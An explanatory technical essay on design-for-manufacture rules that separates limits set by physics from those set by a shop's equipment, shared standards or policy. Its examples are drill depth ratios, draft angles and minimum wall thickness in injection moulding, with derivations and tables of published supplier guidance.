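# Which manufacturability rules come from physics and which from the shop that makes the part

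## What a manufacturability rule says and where its number comes from

Design for manufacture (DFM) is the practice of shaping a product so that a factory can make it without undue trouble or expense. This work happens early, while the product is still a drawing or a computer model, to save money. *Automated Manufacturability Analysis* (Gupta, Regli and colleagues, 1997) explains that design accounts for a small part of a product's cost, but design decisions determine much of the rest, and the cost of a change rises steeply once development is under way. A designer who forgets to round an inside corner can fix it on screen in a minute. If nobody notices, the factory may pay for an expensive operation to produce a sharp corner that serves no purpose.

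Gupta and colleagues trace the practice of designing for manufacture to the Second World War, when designers and production people worked in the same small teams because resources and time were short. After the war, firms split them into separate departments. Designers would finish a drawing before passing it to the manufacturing engineers, who would send it back with complaints. Global competition revived interest in the late 1970s, and some firms tried joint teams again, with mixed results. Professional societies and companies such as General Electric wrote guidebooks listing shapes known to cause trouble, which designers were supposed to avoid. Each entry in such a list is a manufacturability rule, a constraint on a design meant to ensure that someone can make it. Such a rule usually sets a threshold for a geometric quantity.

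Textbook authors, makers of plastics and metals, standards bodies and job shops (firms that make parts to other people's drawings) all write such rules today, and they know different things. A plastics maker knows how its material shrinks but nothing about the customer's press. A job shop knows its own machines very well and benefits from drawings that suit them. The guidance looks much the same whoever wrote it. *Machine Learning-Based Cyber Manufacturing Services*, a 2026 review by Yan, Wang and colleagues, describes the usual forms: pairs of "do" and "don't" examples, such as avoiding a recess that would lock a plastic part into its mould, and recommended dimensions for clips, smallest features and gaps. The designer checks the model against each rule and, where it breaks one, either changes the shape or asks the supplier for an exception.

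The designer can rarely tell from the list which numbers would be the same at another supplier. A company that moves a design to a new supplier needs to know this so that it can recheck the right dimensions. The distinction also matters to students, who can learn once why thick plastic cools slowly but will need to look up the length of a shop's longest cutter again next year. It also matters for proposals to build AI that designs objects while knowing little about people and institutions. Such a system might work out the cooling for itself, but somebody would have to give it the list of cutters.

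### One rule taken apart

A common rule for drilled holes is to keep the depth under ten times the diameter. The geometric quantity is the ratio of depth to diameter, L/d, and the threshold is ten. The threshold prevents jams. A twist drill cuts at its tip, and the metal chips have to travel out along the spiral grooves in its sides, called flutes. In a deep hole the chips pack together, the drill becomes harder to turn, and eventually it snaps off inside a part that may already have hours of work in it. The rule as usually printed omits the last component, the safety margin, which is the difference between ten and the ratio at which drills break.

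Why a ratio, though, and not a depth in millimetres? A rough calculation gives the answer. Take a thin slice of packed chips in a flute, of thickness dz. The flute has cross-sectional area A, and the chips touch its walls along a perimeter p. If the pressure along the flute is σ, the chips push sideways against the walls with some fraction λ of that pressure, and friction with coefficient μ resists their motion with a force μλσp dz. The pressure below the slice must exceed the pressure above it by enough to overcome this friction:

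A dσ = μλσp dz

The pressure at the bottom of a hole of depth L is therefore σ₀ exp(μλpL/A), where σ₀ is the pressure at the mouth. Doubling the drill's diameter d doubles the perimeter and quadruples the area, so p/A is proportional to 1/d, and the exponent depends on the hole's dimensions only through L/d. A depth limit in millimetres would therefore be right for only one size of drill. The exponential also explains why drills tend to jam suddenly, with one that was cutting well at eight diameters jamming a little deeper.

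The model is crude, since small broken chips carried out by coolant hardly pack at all. Even taken at face value, it does not yield the number ten, because the friction terms depend on the metal and the lubricant, and the shape of the flutes matters too. A machinist can also drill deeper, though more slowly, by pulling the drill out every few millimetres to clear the chips. The number may instead come from the length of standard drills. In the common sizes from about 3 to 10 mm, general-purpose drills have flutes roughly nine to eleven diameters long, so a shop using them runs out of flute at about the depth the rule sets as its limit. It is hard to say now whether the people who first wrote the rule down were thinking of chips or of flute length.

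Mechanics explains why this rule is a ratio, but the number ten comes from a mixture of friction, the tools that people happen to stock, and somebody's judgement about how much safety margin to leave. A textbook author, who cannot know the reader's machine, has reason to choose a low number, and a shop that runs its machines unattended overnight has reason to choose a lower one.

Even the geometric quantity in a rule can depend on the order of operations. Gupta and colleagues observe that rules applied directly to a design work well where the process produces something close to the finished shape, and less well in machining, where operations affect one another. Suppose the hole starts at the floor of a recess. If the shop mills the recess first, the drill has only the remaining depth to cut. If the shop drills first, the drill must also cut through the metal that milling will later remove,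 so L/d is larger for the same drawing.

### Four sources of a constraint

A limit on what a designer may draw can come from the process, the equipment, an agreement among firms, or a supplier's own decision.

| Source | What settles the value | In a bakery |
|---|---|---|
| Process limit | Geometry, mechanics, heat or chemistry, once the process and the material are fixed, whoever runs the process | Heat takes roughly four times as long to reach the middle of a loaf twice as thick |
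| Equipment limit | Physics, by way of the machine or tooling that the shop owns | No loaf can be longer than the oven |
| Shared standard | An agreement among many firms on a value that physics leaves open | Trays measure 600 by 400 mm, a size that fits racks and ovens from many makers |
| Shop policy | The supplier's choice about price, delivery time or risk | No orders for fewer than a dozen |

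The change-of-shop test can distinguish process limits from shop limits. If the part, process and material stay the same and only the supplier changes, anything in the rule that changes is not a process limit. For example, the bakery across the street has a longer oven and will sell six loaves at a time, so the maximum loaf length and the minimum order depend on the bakery, but a thick loaf takes just as long to cook through at either one.

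The main weakness of this test is that it can show that a number does not come from physics but not that it does. The trays are the same size across the street too, and screw threads are the same in unconnected shops because firms agreed on them long ago. Shops may also give the same figure because they copied it from the same handbook or bought the same model of machine. Proving that a number which stays the same from shop to shop is a process limit takes a derivation, like the one for chips, or an experiment. Equipment limits and shop policies both fail the test, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to offer more money. The baker may well sell a single loaf at a high enough price, but nobody can bake a two-metre loaf this afternoon in a one-metre oven.

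To "hold the process fixed", we also have to decide how broadly to define it. Some shops own gun drills, long tools with coolant pumped through them at high pressure, which can bore holes a hundred diameters deep or more. If gun drilling counts as drilling, the ten-diameter rule depends on which tools a shop owns, but if the process is drilling with an ordinary twist drill, much more of the rule looks like physics. Yan and colleagues report that it is hard to state the range of shapes a given process can produce, partly because there are so many variants, such as micro-milling and large-scale milling, or machines with vertical and horizontal axes.

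The test is useless if the process is defined too narrowly. Defining it as "milling on this machine, with these cutters" turns every equipment limit into a process limit, because no other shop could run the same process. The definition has to name the physical action, meaning what removes or shapes the material and how, and leave out the size, power and age of the machine. By that standard, gun drilling is a separate process because the chips leave the hole by a different mechanism, while baking bread in an oven twice as long is still the same process. In borderline cases, it is better to state the definition than to argue about the label.

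Developers of software that judges designs had to face this dependence on the shop early, because a program needs its inputs spelled out. Gupta and colleagues remark that "manufacturability" seems to have no universal definition. They define the software's task as taking a design and a set of manufacturing resources, then determining whether the part can be made and how easily. Without the list of resources, a program could still report that a shape breaks a process limit, but not that the part can be made.

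### Universal, shop and machine levels

Process planners had been sorting this knowledge for years from the factory's side. They decide which operations, on which machines and in what order, will turn a block of raw material into the finished part. Textbooks in the tradition of Chang and Wysk, who published an early introduction to automated process planning in 1985, divide a planner's knowledge of processes into three levels. Universal knowledge covers a process in general, shop-level knowledge covers what one factory can do with it, and machine-level knowledge covers a particular machine.

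*Process Capability Models for Equipment Selection* (Gindy, Ratchev and Case, 1994) describes a closely related scheme, intended to let a computer choose machines for a set of parts. The most general level describes a tool of a certain shape, the motions between that tool and the part, and the accuracy and finish that the combination nominally gives. At this level, drilling is a drill turning and advancing relative to the metal. The next level adds the machine. On a lathe the part spins and the drill moves forward, while on a drilling machine the drill does both. The relative motion is identical, but each machine has its own accuracy and finish figures. The last level describes a whole facility, recording which abilities belong to one machine alone and which several machines share.

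These levels classify knowledge by how widely it applies, which matters to a planner. The four sources classify it by why it holds, which matters to a designer, so a single level can include knowledge from several sources. A standard screw thread is universal to a planner because any handbook lists it, but physics doesn't require that particular size. A planner can also classify both the travel of a shop's largest machine and the owner's dislike of small orders as shop-level knowledge without distinguishing between them. Gindy and colleagues choose machines on capability alone and leave planning and scheduling aside, so their scheme includes little shop policy. It does include company habit, because the diagrams that connect each feature, such as a hole or a pocket, with the ways of making it reflect how a particular company likes to machine that feature, even though the elements in the diagrams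 are machine-independent.

Some shops may not be able to achieve a universal value taken from a handbook. Algeo (1994), in *A State-of-the-Art Survey of Methodologies for Representing Manufacturing Process Capabilities*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how an engineer uses the *Machining Data Handbook*. The engineer looks up the operation and material to find a cutting speed, feed and tool material, uses further tables to find the tool's geometry and the cutting fluid, and then calculates the power required. All these values are nominal. Algeo leaves the planner to adjust them to the particular factory, where the machine may be underpowered or the clamps less rigid than the handbook's compilers assumed. A shop with a recent machine may also do better than the printed figure, because new editions lag behind new equipment.

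Algeo defines a process capability as the physical ability of a process to form material to some level of accuracy and precision, then notes that people often describe this ability by the attributes of the equipment. A machine's limit can therefore end up in print as a limit of milling. Quality engineers use "process capability" more narrowly, for the accuracy that a process holds in practice, often expressed as an index called Cpk.

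Commercial software of the time worked around the problem by letting each buyer add local knowledge. CUTDATA, a computer version of the same handbook, offered more than 84,000 machining recommendations for about 1,500 materials, and its makers advertised that firms could add their own experience to the database. Texas Instruments kept separate databases of its cutting tools, tool holders and machine tools. Some shops give customers' designers the same sort of information in a capability sheet, which lists machine sizes, tools and achievable tolerances.

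Algeo also faults handbooks for not recording the reasoning behind process decisions, which is probably their worst fault for anyone trying to trace a number. To adjust a speed for a weaker machine, a planner has to guess what machine the compilers assumed. Moving the rules into software did not solve this problem. Zhao writes in *Learning the Capabilities of Manufacturing Processes Using Data-driven Methods* that the rules coded into process-planning programs usually come from users' experience and may vary from one system to the next. Two programs can therefore hold different limits for the same operation on the same metal, with no record of whether the difference came from a machine, a bad experience or a typing error.

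## Draft angles on injection-moulded parts

Injection moulding produces most bottle caps, toy bricks and computer housings. A machine melts plastic pellets and forces the melt into a closed metal mould, where it hardens. The mould then opens, and pins push the part out. A wall parallel to the direction the mould opens tends to scrape along the metal or stick to it, so designers taper the wall slightly, at what is called the draft angle. *Draft Angle*, a guide from the engineering plastics maker Envalior, recommends one to three degrees for most parts. One degree shifts the top of a 100 mm high wall by about 1.7 mm, which can matter if something has to fit inside.

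### Why a cooling part grips the mould

A mould for a cup has a hollow half, the cavity, which shapes the outside, and a solid half, the core, which shapes the inside. The melt fills the gap between them and freezes from both faces inwards. Plastic shrinks as it cools, and an unconstrained cup would get smaller all over, including its inside diameter. The steel core blocks this because it hardly shrinks by comparison, so the wall stays stretched around it like a rubber band around a jar.

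Engineers call the tension around the cup's wall "hoop stress". It presses the plastic against the core, creating friction that resists sliding the cup off. On the outside, the plastic tends to pull away from the cavity. The cup therefore usually stays on the core when the mould opens, so mould makers put the ejector pins on that side.

### The force needed to push the part off

Pontes, Pouzada and colleagues (2005), in *Ejection Force of Tubular Injection Moldings. Part II*, calculated the ejection force for a thin tube with wall thickness H and length L. The tube's inner radius r changes slightly along its length because of the draft angle φ. The hoop stress σ(x) is the tension around the tube at distance x along it, averaged through the wall, just before ejection. The coefficient of friction μ is the ratio of the friction force to the force pressing the plastic against the steel.

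Take a ring of the tube of length dx and imagine cutting it in half. Tension in the wall pulls the halves together with a force 2σH dx, while the core pushes them apart with a pressure p over a width 2r. With a correction for the taper, these forces balance when

p = σH cos φ / r

The ring touches the core over an area 2πr dx / cos φ. Multiplying pressure by area gives a pressing force of 2πHσ dx, and the radius has cancelled out. At the same hoop stress, a wide tube presses on its core no harder in total than a narrow one. Adding up all the rings gives the total pressing force:

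N = 2πH × ∫₀ᴸ σ(x) dx

Friction resists ejection with a force μN cos φ along the axis. The sloping core also pushes the part towards its narrow end with a force N sin φ, which helps. The ejection force F is the difference between them:

F = μN cos φ − N sin φ = cos φ (μ − tan φ) × 2πH × ∫₀ᴸ σ(x) dx

The hoop stress itself comes from the shrinkage that the core has prevented. In the simplest case

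σ = E/(1 − ν) × ⅓ ln(vₛ/vₑ)

where E is the stiffness of the plastic at the ejection temperature and ν is Poisson's ratio, which measures how much a material narrows when stretched. The volume of a gram of plastic is vₛ when it solidifies and vₑ at ejection, and a third of the logarithm of their ratio is the shrinkage in one direction. A part ejected hot grips weakly for two reasons, since the plastic is softer and has shrunk less. Pontes and colleagues subtract a further term if the wall becomes thinner inside the mould, because a thinner wall has a smaller average circumference and so stretches less.

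Pontes and colleagues compared their model with forces measured on an instrumented mould. The predictions were off by an average of 4.4% for polypropylene, and by 1% for polystyrene as the core temperature varied. They also varied the holding pressure, which the machine applies to pack in more plastic as the part solidifies. The model agreed well with the measurements for polystyrene and polycarbonate, except at low and very high pressures. They suspect that their simulation misjudged the temperature when plastic came away from the cavity wall, and that high pressure changed the friction.

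The average error of 1% must be partly luck, because the friction coefficients were estimates (0.18 for polypropylene, 0.2 for polystyrene and 0.3 for polycarbonate). At one degree of draft, changing the coefficient from 0.20 to 0.22 raises the predicted force by 11%. More impressively, the model predicts the trends correctly. With polypropylene, for example, both the measured and predicted forces rose and then fell as the holding pressure increased.

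### What one or two degrees can do

According to the formula, the force falls to zero when tan φ equals μ. At steeper angles, friction cannot hold the part, and the core pushes it off. The table gives this angle for each plastic, along with the force that remains at ordinary draft angles if the hoop stress stays the same.

| Plastic | μ | Angle at which friction no longer holds | Force at 1°, as a share of the force with no draft | Force at 3° |
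|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polypropylene | 0.18 | 10.2° | 90% | 71% |
| Polystyrene | 0.2 | 11.3° | 91% | 74% |
| Polycarbonate | 0.3 | 16.7° | 94% | 82% |

The usual draft of one to three degrees is far too small to overcome friction. At one degree, the ejector pins still have to supply at least nine-tenths of the force.

The answer is that it shortens the distance over which the part rubs. Suppose the plastic would shrink by a fraction ε if the core let it. Around a core of radius R, the inside of the wall would then spring inwards by εR. Once the part has slid a distance s towards the narrow end, the metal beside each point on the wall has receded by s tan φ. Contact ends when the two are equal:

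s = εR / tan φ

In *Study of ejection forces in injection moulding of thin-walled tubular mouldings*, Martins, Ferreira and colleagues describe polystyrene cups made at the University of Minho in Portugal, 60 mm across and 60 mm long, with 0.35° of draft. Two days after moulding, the inside diameter had shrunk by 0.5 to 0.6%. With ε = 0.5% and R = 30 mm, the wall springs inwards by 0.15 mm and rubs for about 25 mm during ejection. The same cup would rub for 9 mm at one degree of draft, 3 mm at three degrees, and the whole 60 mm with no draft. The real distances are probably shorter, because some of the shrinkage happened after the cup had left the mould.

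Envalior says the clearance appears as soon as the mould starts to open. That is about right for the cavity side, where the plastic has already pulled away, but on the core it takes a few millimetres of travel. The gap also lets air in. Without that air, a closed cup sliding off its core creates a partial vacuum, which on a core 60 mm across could add as much as about 280 N to the force needed to remove it.

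### Temperature, polish and pressure

Maciariello, Lucchetta and Sorgato (2024), in *Analysis of the effect of draft angle and surface roughness on ejection*, varied the draft angle, core polish and moulding conditions in tests at the University of Padova. They moulded a small open box, 14.4 by 11.6 by 10.7 mm with walls 1.2 mm thick, from polypropylene and from cyclic olefin copolymer (COC), a stiffer plastic. Two of the core's four side faces had a draft of 0.25, 1 or 2 degrees and one of three grades of polish. The other two faces always had a draft of 8 degrees, so that they would add little to the ejection force. They moulded each plastic at two mould temperatures and two holding pressures. Across all 72 combinations of these variables, a sensor behind the ejector pins recorded the peak force in 360 ejections.

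| Change | Effect on peak force, polypropylene | Effect on peak force, COC |
|---|---|---|
| Draft from 0.25° to 1° | −6.9 N | −6.7 N |
| Draft from 1° to 2° | −1.9 N | −2.0 N |
| Warmer mould (35 to 60 °C for polypropylene, 105 to 125 °C for COC) | −29.8 N | +26.8 N |
| Holding pressure from 50 to 100 bar | +4.6 N | +13.0 N |

More draft always reduced the force, but most of the reduction came below 1 degree. The formula for the tube predicts that the force falls almost linearly with tan φ, so the step from 1 to 2 degrees should have reduced it about a third more than the step from 0.25 to 1. Instead, it reduced the force less than a third as much. One plausible explanation, which a model with a single constant μ leaves out, is that the plastic fills the fine polishing marks on the core, and even a slight taper lifts it clear of them early.

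The mould's temperature affected the force needed to remove the part far more than its draft did. Raising the temperature lowered the force for polypropylene and increased it for COC. Warm polypropylene softens and grips the core less tightly, as the formula for hoop stress implies. COC stays stiff until close to 137 °C, so at 125 °C it gripped just as firmly. It also copied the core's surface more closely, which Maciariello and colleagues think made it harder to remove. If the force changes linearly between the two temperatures tested, warming the polypropylene mould by about 7 °C would lower it as much as increasing the draft from 0.25° to 2°.

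The effect of polish also depended on the plastic. COC needed the least force to come off the smoothest core, 31.6 N, and almost 24 N more on the roughest. Polypropylene needed the most force on the smoothest core, 35.2 N, and the least on the middle grade, 30.6 N. Rough metal interlocks with the plastic, but very smooth metal touches more of it and sticks. The experiment used one tiny box with taper varied on only half its sides, so these forces can't be assumed to hold for a larger part such as a bucket. But the moulder chooses the temperature, pressure and polish, usually after the designer has finished, and each of these changes how much draft the part needs.

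Other experiments make those choices even harder to put into a general rule. The Padova boxes held on more tightly at higher holding pressure. In *Effect of melt viscosity on the ejection force in injection moulds*, Pontes, Brito and Pouzada found that holding pressure had only a slight effect with polypropylene tubes 146 mm long, and none with one of their two grades. Ejecting those tubes took between 1,000 and 2,800 N, with more force needed in a cold mould or after a longer cooling time.

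Coating the mould's core can also greatly reduce the ejection force, as Martins and colleagues found with both a diamond-like carbon film and tungsten disulphide. But a core can be too slippery. With the tungsten disulphide coating and a 55 °C mould, cups of polylactic acid (a plastic made from plant sugars) stayed in the cavity every time, where the ejector could not reach them.

In *Ejection Forces and Friction Coefficients from Injection Molding Experiments Using Rapid Tooled Inserts*, Kinsella, Lilly and colleagues came close to running the change-of-shop test in a laboratory. They moulded the same untapered polystyrene canister on two core materials, with a steel cavity each time. Ejecting it took 344 to 424 N from a steel core and 610 to 939 N from a 3D-printed epoxy core. The core's surface may not explain the whole difference, because epoxy conducts heat badly and those canisters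 needed two minutes or more to cool instead of 15 seconds or less. A shop with epoxy moulds would face the same difficulty, though, and would have good reason to ask for more draft.

### Comparing published tables

Moulders and plastics makers both publish guidance on draft angles for designers. Protolabs, which publishes *Draft Angle Guidelines for Injection Molding*, moulds parts to order, often in small quantities. Texas Injection Molding is also a moulder. DuPont's *General Design Principles* is a handbook for users of its plastics.

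| Publisher | Smooth wall | Textured wall |
|---|---|---|
| Protolabs | 0.5° strongly advised, 1–2° in most situations | 3° for a light texture, 5° or more for a heavy one |
| Texas Injection Molding | 1° minimum, 1.5–2° where appearance matters | 3° for textures under 0.015 mm deep, at least 5° for 0.025–0.050 mm |
| DuPont, for its unreinforced acetal and PBT plastics | 0–¼° up to 25 mm deep, ½° beyond that | Add 1° for each 0.025 mm of depth |
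| Envalior | 0.5° minimum, 1–3° typical | Add 0.4° for each 0.1 mm of depth |

A smooth wall 20 mm deep therefore needs at least half a degree of draft at one moulder and at least one degree at the other. Because the minimum changes from shop to shop, it is not a process limit. Protolabs tells designers that the smallest possible draft depends on the manufacturer as well as on the material and the shape. DuPont's figures are lower still, perhaps because its plastics slide well, or because it sells plastic and doesn't bear the cost of parts that stick in the mould.

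Differences within DuPont's table are better evidence of the material's effect, because the figures all come from one publisher. For shallow parts, the table lists 0 to ⅛° for plain nylon, ¼ to ½° for fibre-reinforced nylon, and ½° for DuPont's PET polyester. A designer could expect a similar ordering at any competent moulder, even where the angles are larger.

Protolabs also publishes a table of recommended draft by wall depth and thickness. For a wall one inch (25 mm) deep, it gives 2° if the wall is 1.5 mm thick, 1° at 2 mm and 0.5° above 2.5 mm. Grip doesn't explain this pattern, because the ejection force in the formula increases with H, so a thicker wall should need more draft. A thick wall does withstand the push of the ejector pins better, which may explain part of the pattern. Protolabs also cites its practice of milling many moulds from aluminium. A thin, deep wall needs a thin,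 deep slot in the mould, and a long, thin cutter has to reach the bottom. Two degrees on each side make a one-inch slot 1.8 mm wider at the mouth than at the bottom, which leaves room for a thicker cutter. Steel production moulds contain more separate inserts and may not need the extra taper. So the limits of the mould maker's equipment account for part of this draft.

Fictiv, another supplier of moulded parts, publishes almost the same table as Protolabs. For walls 1.5 and 2 inches deep, the combinations of thickness and angle match. The tables seem more likely to share a source than to agree because the numbers are physical, so applying the change-of-shop test to these two companies alone could mislead.

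Some draft rules concern the mould rather than the plastic. At a shut-off, where two pieces of the mould slide against each other as it closes, a taper stops the metal from wearing. Protolabs sets a minimum of 3° there, while Envalior recommends 7°, with a minimum of 5°.

### Extra draft for textured surfaces

A leather-grain or matt finish on a plastic part comes from a pattern of tiny pits in the mould. Plastic fills the pits and forms bumps, which have to come out of the pits when the part is removed. If the part moves exactly parallel to the mould wall, the bumps scrape against the edges of the pits. A taper moves the part's wall away from the metal as the part slides out.

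Many guides recommend adding draft in proportion to the depth of the texture. The 31st edition of *Machinery's Handbook*, a standard reference for machinists, recommends at least one extra degree for every 0.025 mm of depth, and DuPont gives the same figure. Fictiv and the engineering website eFunda recommend 1.5 degrees for the same depth.

Geometry explains why the draft allowance should grow with texture depth. A bump of height t clears the wall after a travel of t / tan φ, where φ is the draft angle. At one degree per 0.025 mm of depth, the travel is about 1.4 mm for any ordinary texture, because the angle grows in step with the depth. At 1.5 degrees per 0.025 mm, it is a little under 1 mm. The rule therefore reflects a choice to let a bump drag for about a millimetre. The 0.025 mm increment is simply a thousandth of an inch. How much the dragging shows depends on the plastic, the slope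 of the pits and how fussy the customer is.

Envalior's allowance of 0.4° per 0.1 mm is a tenth of DuPont's and would let a bump drag for 14 mm. A misplaced decimal point seems likely, because 0.4° per 0.01 mm would match DuPont's figure exactly. A designer who knew the geometry would at least suspect the number, which the table alone gives no reason to doubt.

The moulders' fixed angles are larger than those the proportional rule gives. For a texture 0.015 mm deep, DuPont's rule adds 0.6° to a base of half a degree or less, while Texas Injection Molding asks for at least 3°. Fictiv suggests 10° or more for leather or snakeskin patterns, whereas eFunda gives 7.5° for a leather grain 0.125 mm deep. A large allowance costs a moulder nothing and protects it from rejected parts, so shop policy probably accounts for some of the difference.

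The guides also disagree about polish. Envalior and Fictiv say that smooth surfaces need less draft than textured ones. Texas Injection Molding warns that polished surfaces grip the mould more, so it increases the draft on cosmetic faces. The Padova results suggest that either view can be right for very smooth surfaces, depending on the plastic, since the finest polish was the best for COC and the worst for polypropylene.

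### Parts with no draft

Straight walls can be moulded without draft, so it is not a strict process limit. Kinsella and colleagues routinely moulded a straight-walled canister on steel, although they put four vent holes in its base to prevent a vacuum. The barrel of a disposable syringe is a more familiar example, because the plunger has to seal along its whole length. When bvanhiel (2010) asked on the engineering forum Eng-Tips how moulders make such barrels, one respondent pointed to a stripper plate, which pushes on the whole rim at once instead of at a few points, as pins do. The respondent added that the core must be draw-polished, that is, polished in the direction the part slides.

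These methods cost money and do not always work. Plastics Technology's *How to Demold Parts Faster, With Less Stress and Surface Defects* describes a military battery case 6.5 inches (165 mm) deep with 0.15° of draft, a taper of only 0.4 mm on each side over the full depth. The moulder, Prototype & Plastic Mold, first used a three-part mould with a cavity that split open, but still had to scrap up to 20% of the cases.

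The company then licensed a patented way of opening the mould. The machine draws the core back slightly, sometimes by as little as 0.25 mm, while a stripper plate or compressed air holds the part in the cavity. This breaks the part's grip on the core and lets the part shrink away from the cavity wall before ejection. The company's process engineer told the magazine that a simpler two-part mould now sufficed, that it cost 30 to 35% less than the old one, and that the cycle time fell by a third. These figures come from a licensee and cover one product, so other moulders might save less. The method also needs mould halves that stay exactly parallel and a machine that can move its ejectors while the core retracts. A shop without such a machine would have to ask for more draft on the battery case or build the more expensive mould.

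## Minimum wall thickness in moulded parts

A plastic wall can be too thin to mould. The molten plastic starts to freeze as soon as it touches the steel mould, and if it freezes through before reaching the far end, the part comes out incomplete, a defect moulders call a short shot. Design guides therefore list a minimum wall thickness for each plastic, typically about 0.6 mm for polypropylene and 1 mm for polycarbonate.

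### Filling before freezing

Treat the wall as a flat slot of thickness h between two steel faces. Melt of viscosity η enters at one end under a constant pressure P and has to travel a distance L. Once the front has travelled a distance x, the standard result for slow flow between parallel plates gives its speed:

dx/dt = Ph² / (12ηx)

The front slows as it advances, because the same pressure has to push an ever longer strip of melt. Integrating from 0 to L gives the filling time:

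filling time = 6ηL² / (Ph²)

Meanwhile, heat leaves through both faces. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Simplified model for thermal mold sizing* treats this as one-dimensional conduction in a slab that starts at a uniform temperature and, in the simplest case, touches the mould perfectly. With these assumptions, the middle of the wall solidifies after

freezing time = Ch²/α, where C = (1/π²) ln[(4/π)(Tₘ − T₀)/(Tₛ − T₀)]

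Here Tₘ is the temperature of the melt, T₀ that of the mould, and Tₛ the temperature at which the plastic stops flowing. The thermal diffusivity α measures how quickly heat spreads through the material. The thinnest wall that fills is the one for which the two times are equal:

h = √L × (6ηα / CP)^¼

In a thinner wall, the melt flows more slowly and has less time before it solidifies. Its speed and the time available are each proportional to the square of the thickness, so the minimum thickness varies inversely with the fourth root of the pressure. Doubling the press's pressure therefore multiplies the minimum by 2^(−¼), or 0.84, a reduction of only 16%. Halving the minimum would take sixteen times the pressure. Halving the flow length reduces the minimum by 29%, and a mould maker can sometimes do this by moving the gate (the opening where melt enters) from one end of the part to the middle.

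### An example in polypropylene

*Internal Induction Heating for Local Heating in Injection Molding* (Do, Huynh et al., 2025) lists a density of about 0.905 g/cm³, a specific heat of about 2,100 J/(kg·K) and a melting point of 160 to 170 °C for the polypropylene used in the study. With a typical thermal conductivity of 0.2 W/(m·K), the thermal diffusivity is 0.105 mm²/s. For melt at 240 °C in a mould at 40 °C, C is 0.072, and a 1 mm wall freezes in 0.69 seconds.

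If the melt has to travel 150 mm at a pressure of 100 MPa and its viscosity is 100 Pa·s, a reasonable figure for a moulding grade in fast flow, the formula gives a minimum wall thickness of 0.67 mm. At 200 MPa it gives 0.56 mm.

Those temperatures come from *Optimization of Injection Molding Processing Parameters for Thin-Walled Plastic Parts* (Ozdemir Potuk, Oksuz and colleagues, 2025), which simulated the flow of polypropylene with 10% talc into a long spiral mould at four wall thicknesses and a range of pressures. At 20 MPa the melt never filled the spiral, so the time at which it stopped moving is a fair test of the freezing formula.

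| Wall thickness | Flow stops, simulated | Freezing time, formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 0.43 s | 0.17 s |
| 1.5 mm | 1.61 s | 1.54 s |
| 2.7 mm | 5.03 s | 4.99 s |
| 3.0 mm | 6.13 s | 6.17 s |

The match at the three larger thicknesses is partly luck, because the conductivity and the freezing temperature are rounded values. But the nearly fourfold rise from 1.5 to 3.0 mm doesn't depend on either value. For the thinnest wall, the simulated time may include the melt's brief passage through the channels leading to the spiral.

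The formula is less accurate for distance. For a 2.7 mm wall at 180 MPa, it predicts 3.3 m of flow. The simulation gave 2.3 m, and when Ozdemir Potuk and colleagues moulded the part, the plastic travelled 1.6 m. The error in thickness is smaller. The formula gives a 1.9 mm wall for 1.6 m of flow, when the part needed 2.7 mm. One reason for the error is that the formula assumes the whole slot stays open until the middle freezes, whereas in a real mould a frozen skin narrows the passage from the start. Another is that the melt loses some pressure before it reaches the spiral.

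### Melt that thins as it flows

The derivation also assumes a constant viscosity and ignores the heat that friction generates in the melt. In the simulations of the 2.7 mm wall, that heat raised the temperature at the front by only about 10 °C at most. The viscosity assumption matters more, because molten plastics become much runnier when sheared quickly. DuPont therefore advises moulders to inject nylon faster when a part is hard to fill. Simulations of mould filling, such as those in *Simplex space-time meshes in thermally coupled two-phase flow simulations of mold filling* (Karyofylli, Wendling and colleagues, 2019), let the viscosity vary with both shear rate and temperature.

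A simple way to include the effect is to let the shear stress in the melt grow as the shear rate raised to a power n. A value of 1 means constant viscosity, and many plastics in fast flow are nearer a third. Repeating the derivation gives

h ∝ L^((n+1)/(3n+1)) × P^(−1/(3n+1))

With n = 1 this is the earlier formula. With n = ⅓, the minimum wall grows as the two-thirds power of the flow length and falls as the square root of the pressure. The flow length should therefore grow as the thickness to the power 1.5, instead of 2.

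BASF's *Injection molding of Ultrason* contains measurements that can distinguish between the two predictions. Ultrason is a family of heat-resistant plastics, and BASF measured how far each grade flowed in spiral moulds of four thicknesses, with the injection pressure capped, for example at 100 MPa. The table compares the results for one polysulfone grade, S 2010, with both predictions, which are scaled to match the measured flow length at 1 mm.

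| Spiral thickness | Measured flow | Constant viscosity | n = ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 mm | 90 mm | 90 mm | 90 mm |
| 1.5 mm | 195 mm | 203 mm | 165 mm |
| 2.0 mm | 280 mm | 360 mm | 255 mm |
| 2.5 mm | 380 mm | 563 mm | 356 mm |

Across the 18 combinations of grade and temperature that BASF lists, increasing the wall thickness from 1 to 2.5 mm multiplied the flow length by 3 to 5.9, most often by about 4. The predicted factor is 6.25 for a melt with constant viscosity and 3.95 for a shear-thinning melt with a power-law index n of ⅓.

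If n is about a third, doubling the pressure reduces the minimum wall by 29%, so the 16% figure understates how much a higher-pressure press helps. BASF's table doesn't vary the pressure, but the polypropylene simulations give a rough check. In them, the 3.0 mm spiral filled at 140 MPa, and the 2.7 mm spiral filled at 180 MPa, which is 29% higher. The thinner spiral should need 52% more pressure if viscosity is constant, or 23% more if n = ⅓. The pressures tried were 20 to 40 MPa apart in this range, so the comparison can't determine n exactly.

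Even on the more generous estimate, halving the wall thickness quadruples the pressure needed to fill the part. A part that fills at 100 MPa would then need 400 MPa, well beyond ordinary machines. Higher pressure also pushes the mould halves apart harder, so the shop needs a press with more clamping force. The available pressure depends on the shop's equipment, but raising it reduces the minimum wall thickness less than proportionally.

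The grade of plastic can matter just as much. At 2 mm and the same temperatures, BASF's three unreinforced polysulfone grades flowed 280, 230 and 155 mm. With n = ⅓, the grade that flowed least would need a wall almost 50% thicker than the one that flowed furthest to cover the same distance, although a designer's table might list all three as "polysulfone".

### What the published minimums record

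Several moulders publish minimum walls for polypropylene. Protomold is an earlier name of Protolabs.

| Publisher | Minimum wall, polypropylene |
|---|---|
| Protomold | 0.025 in |
| Fictiv | 0.025 in (0.64 mm) |
| Xcentric's *Top 5 Design Tips* | 0.025 in |
| Protolabs' *Design Guidelines* | 0.035 in |
| Protolabs' *Design for Mouldability* | 0.64 mm |
| FacFox | 0.035 in, printed beside 0.635 mm |

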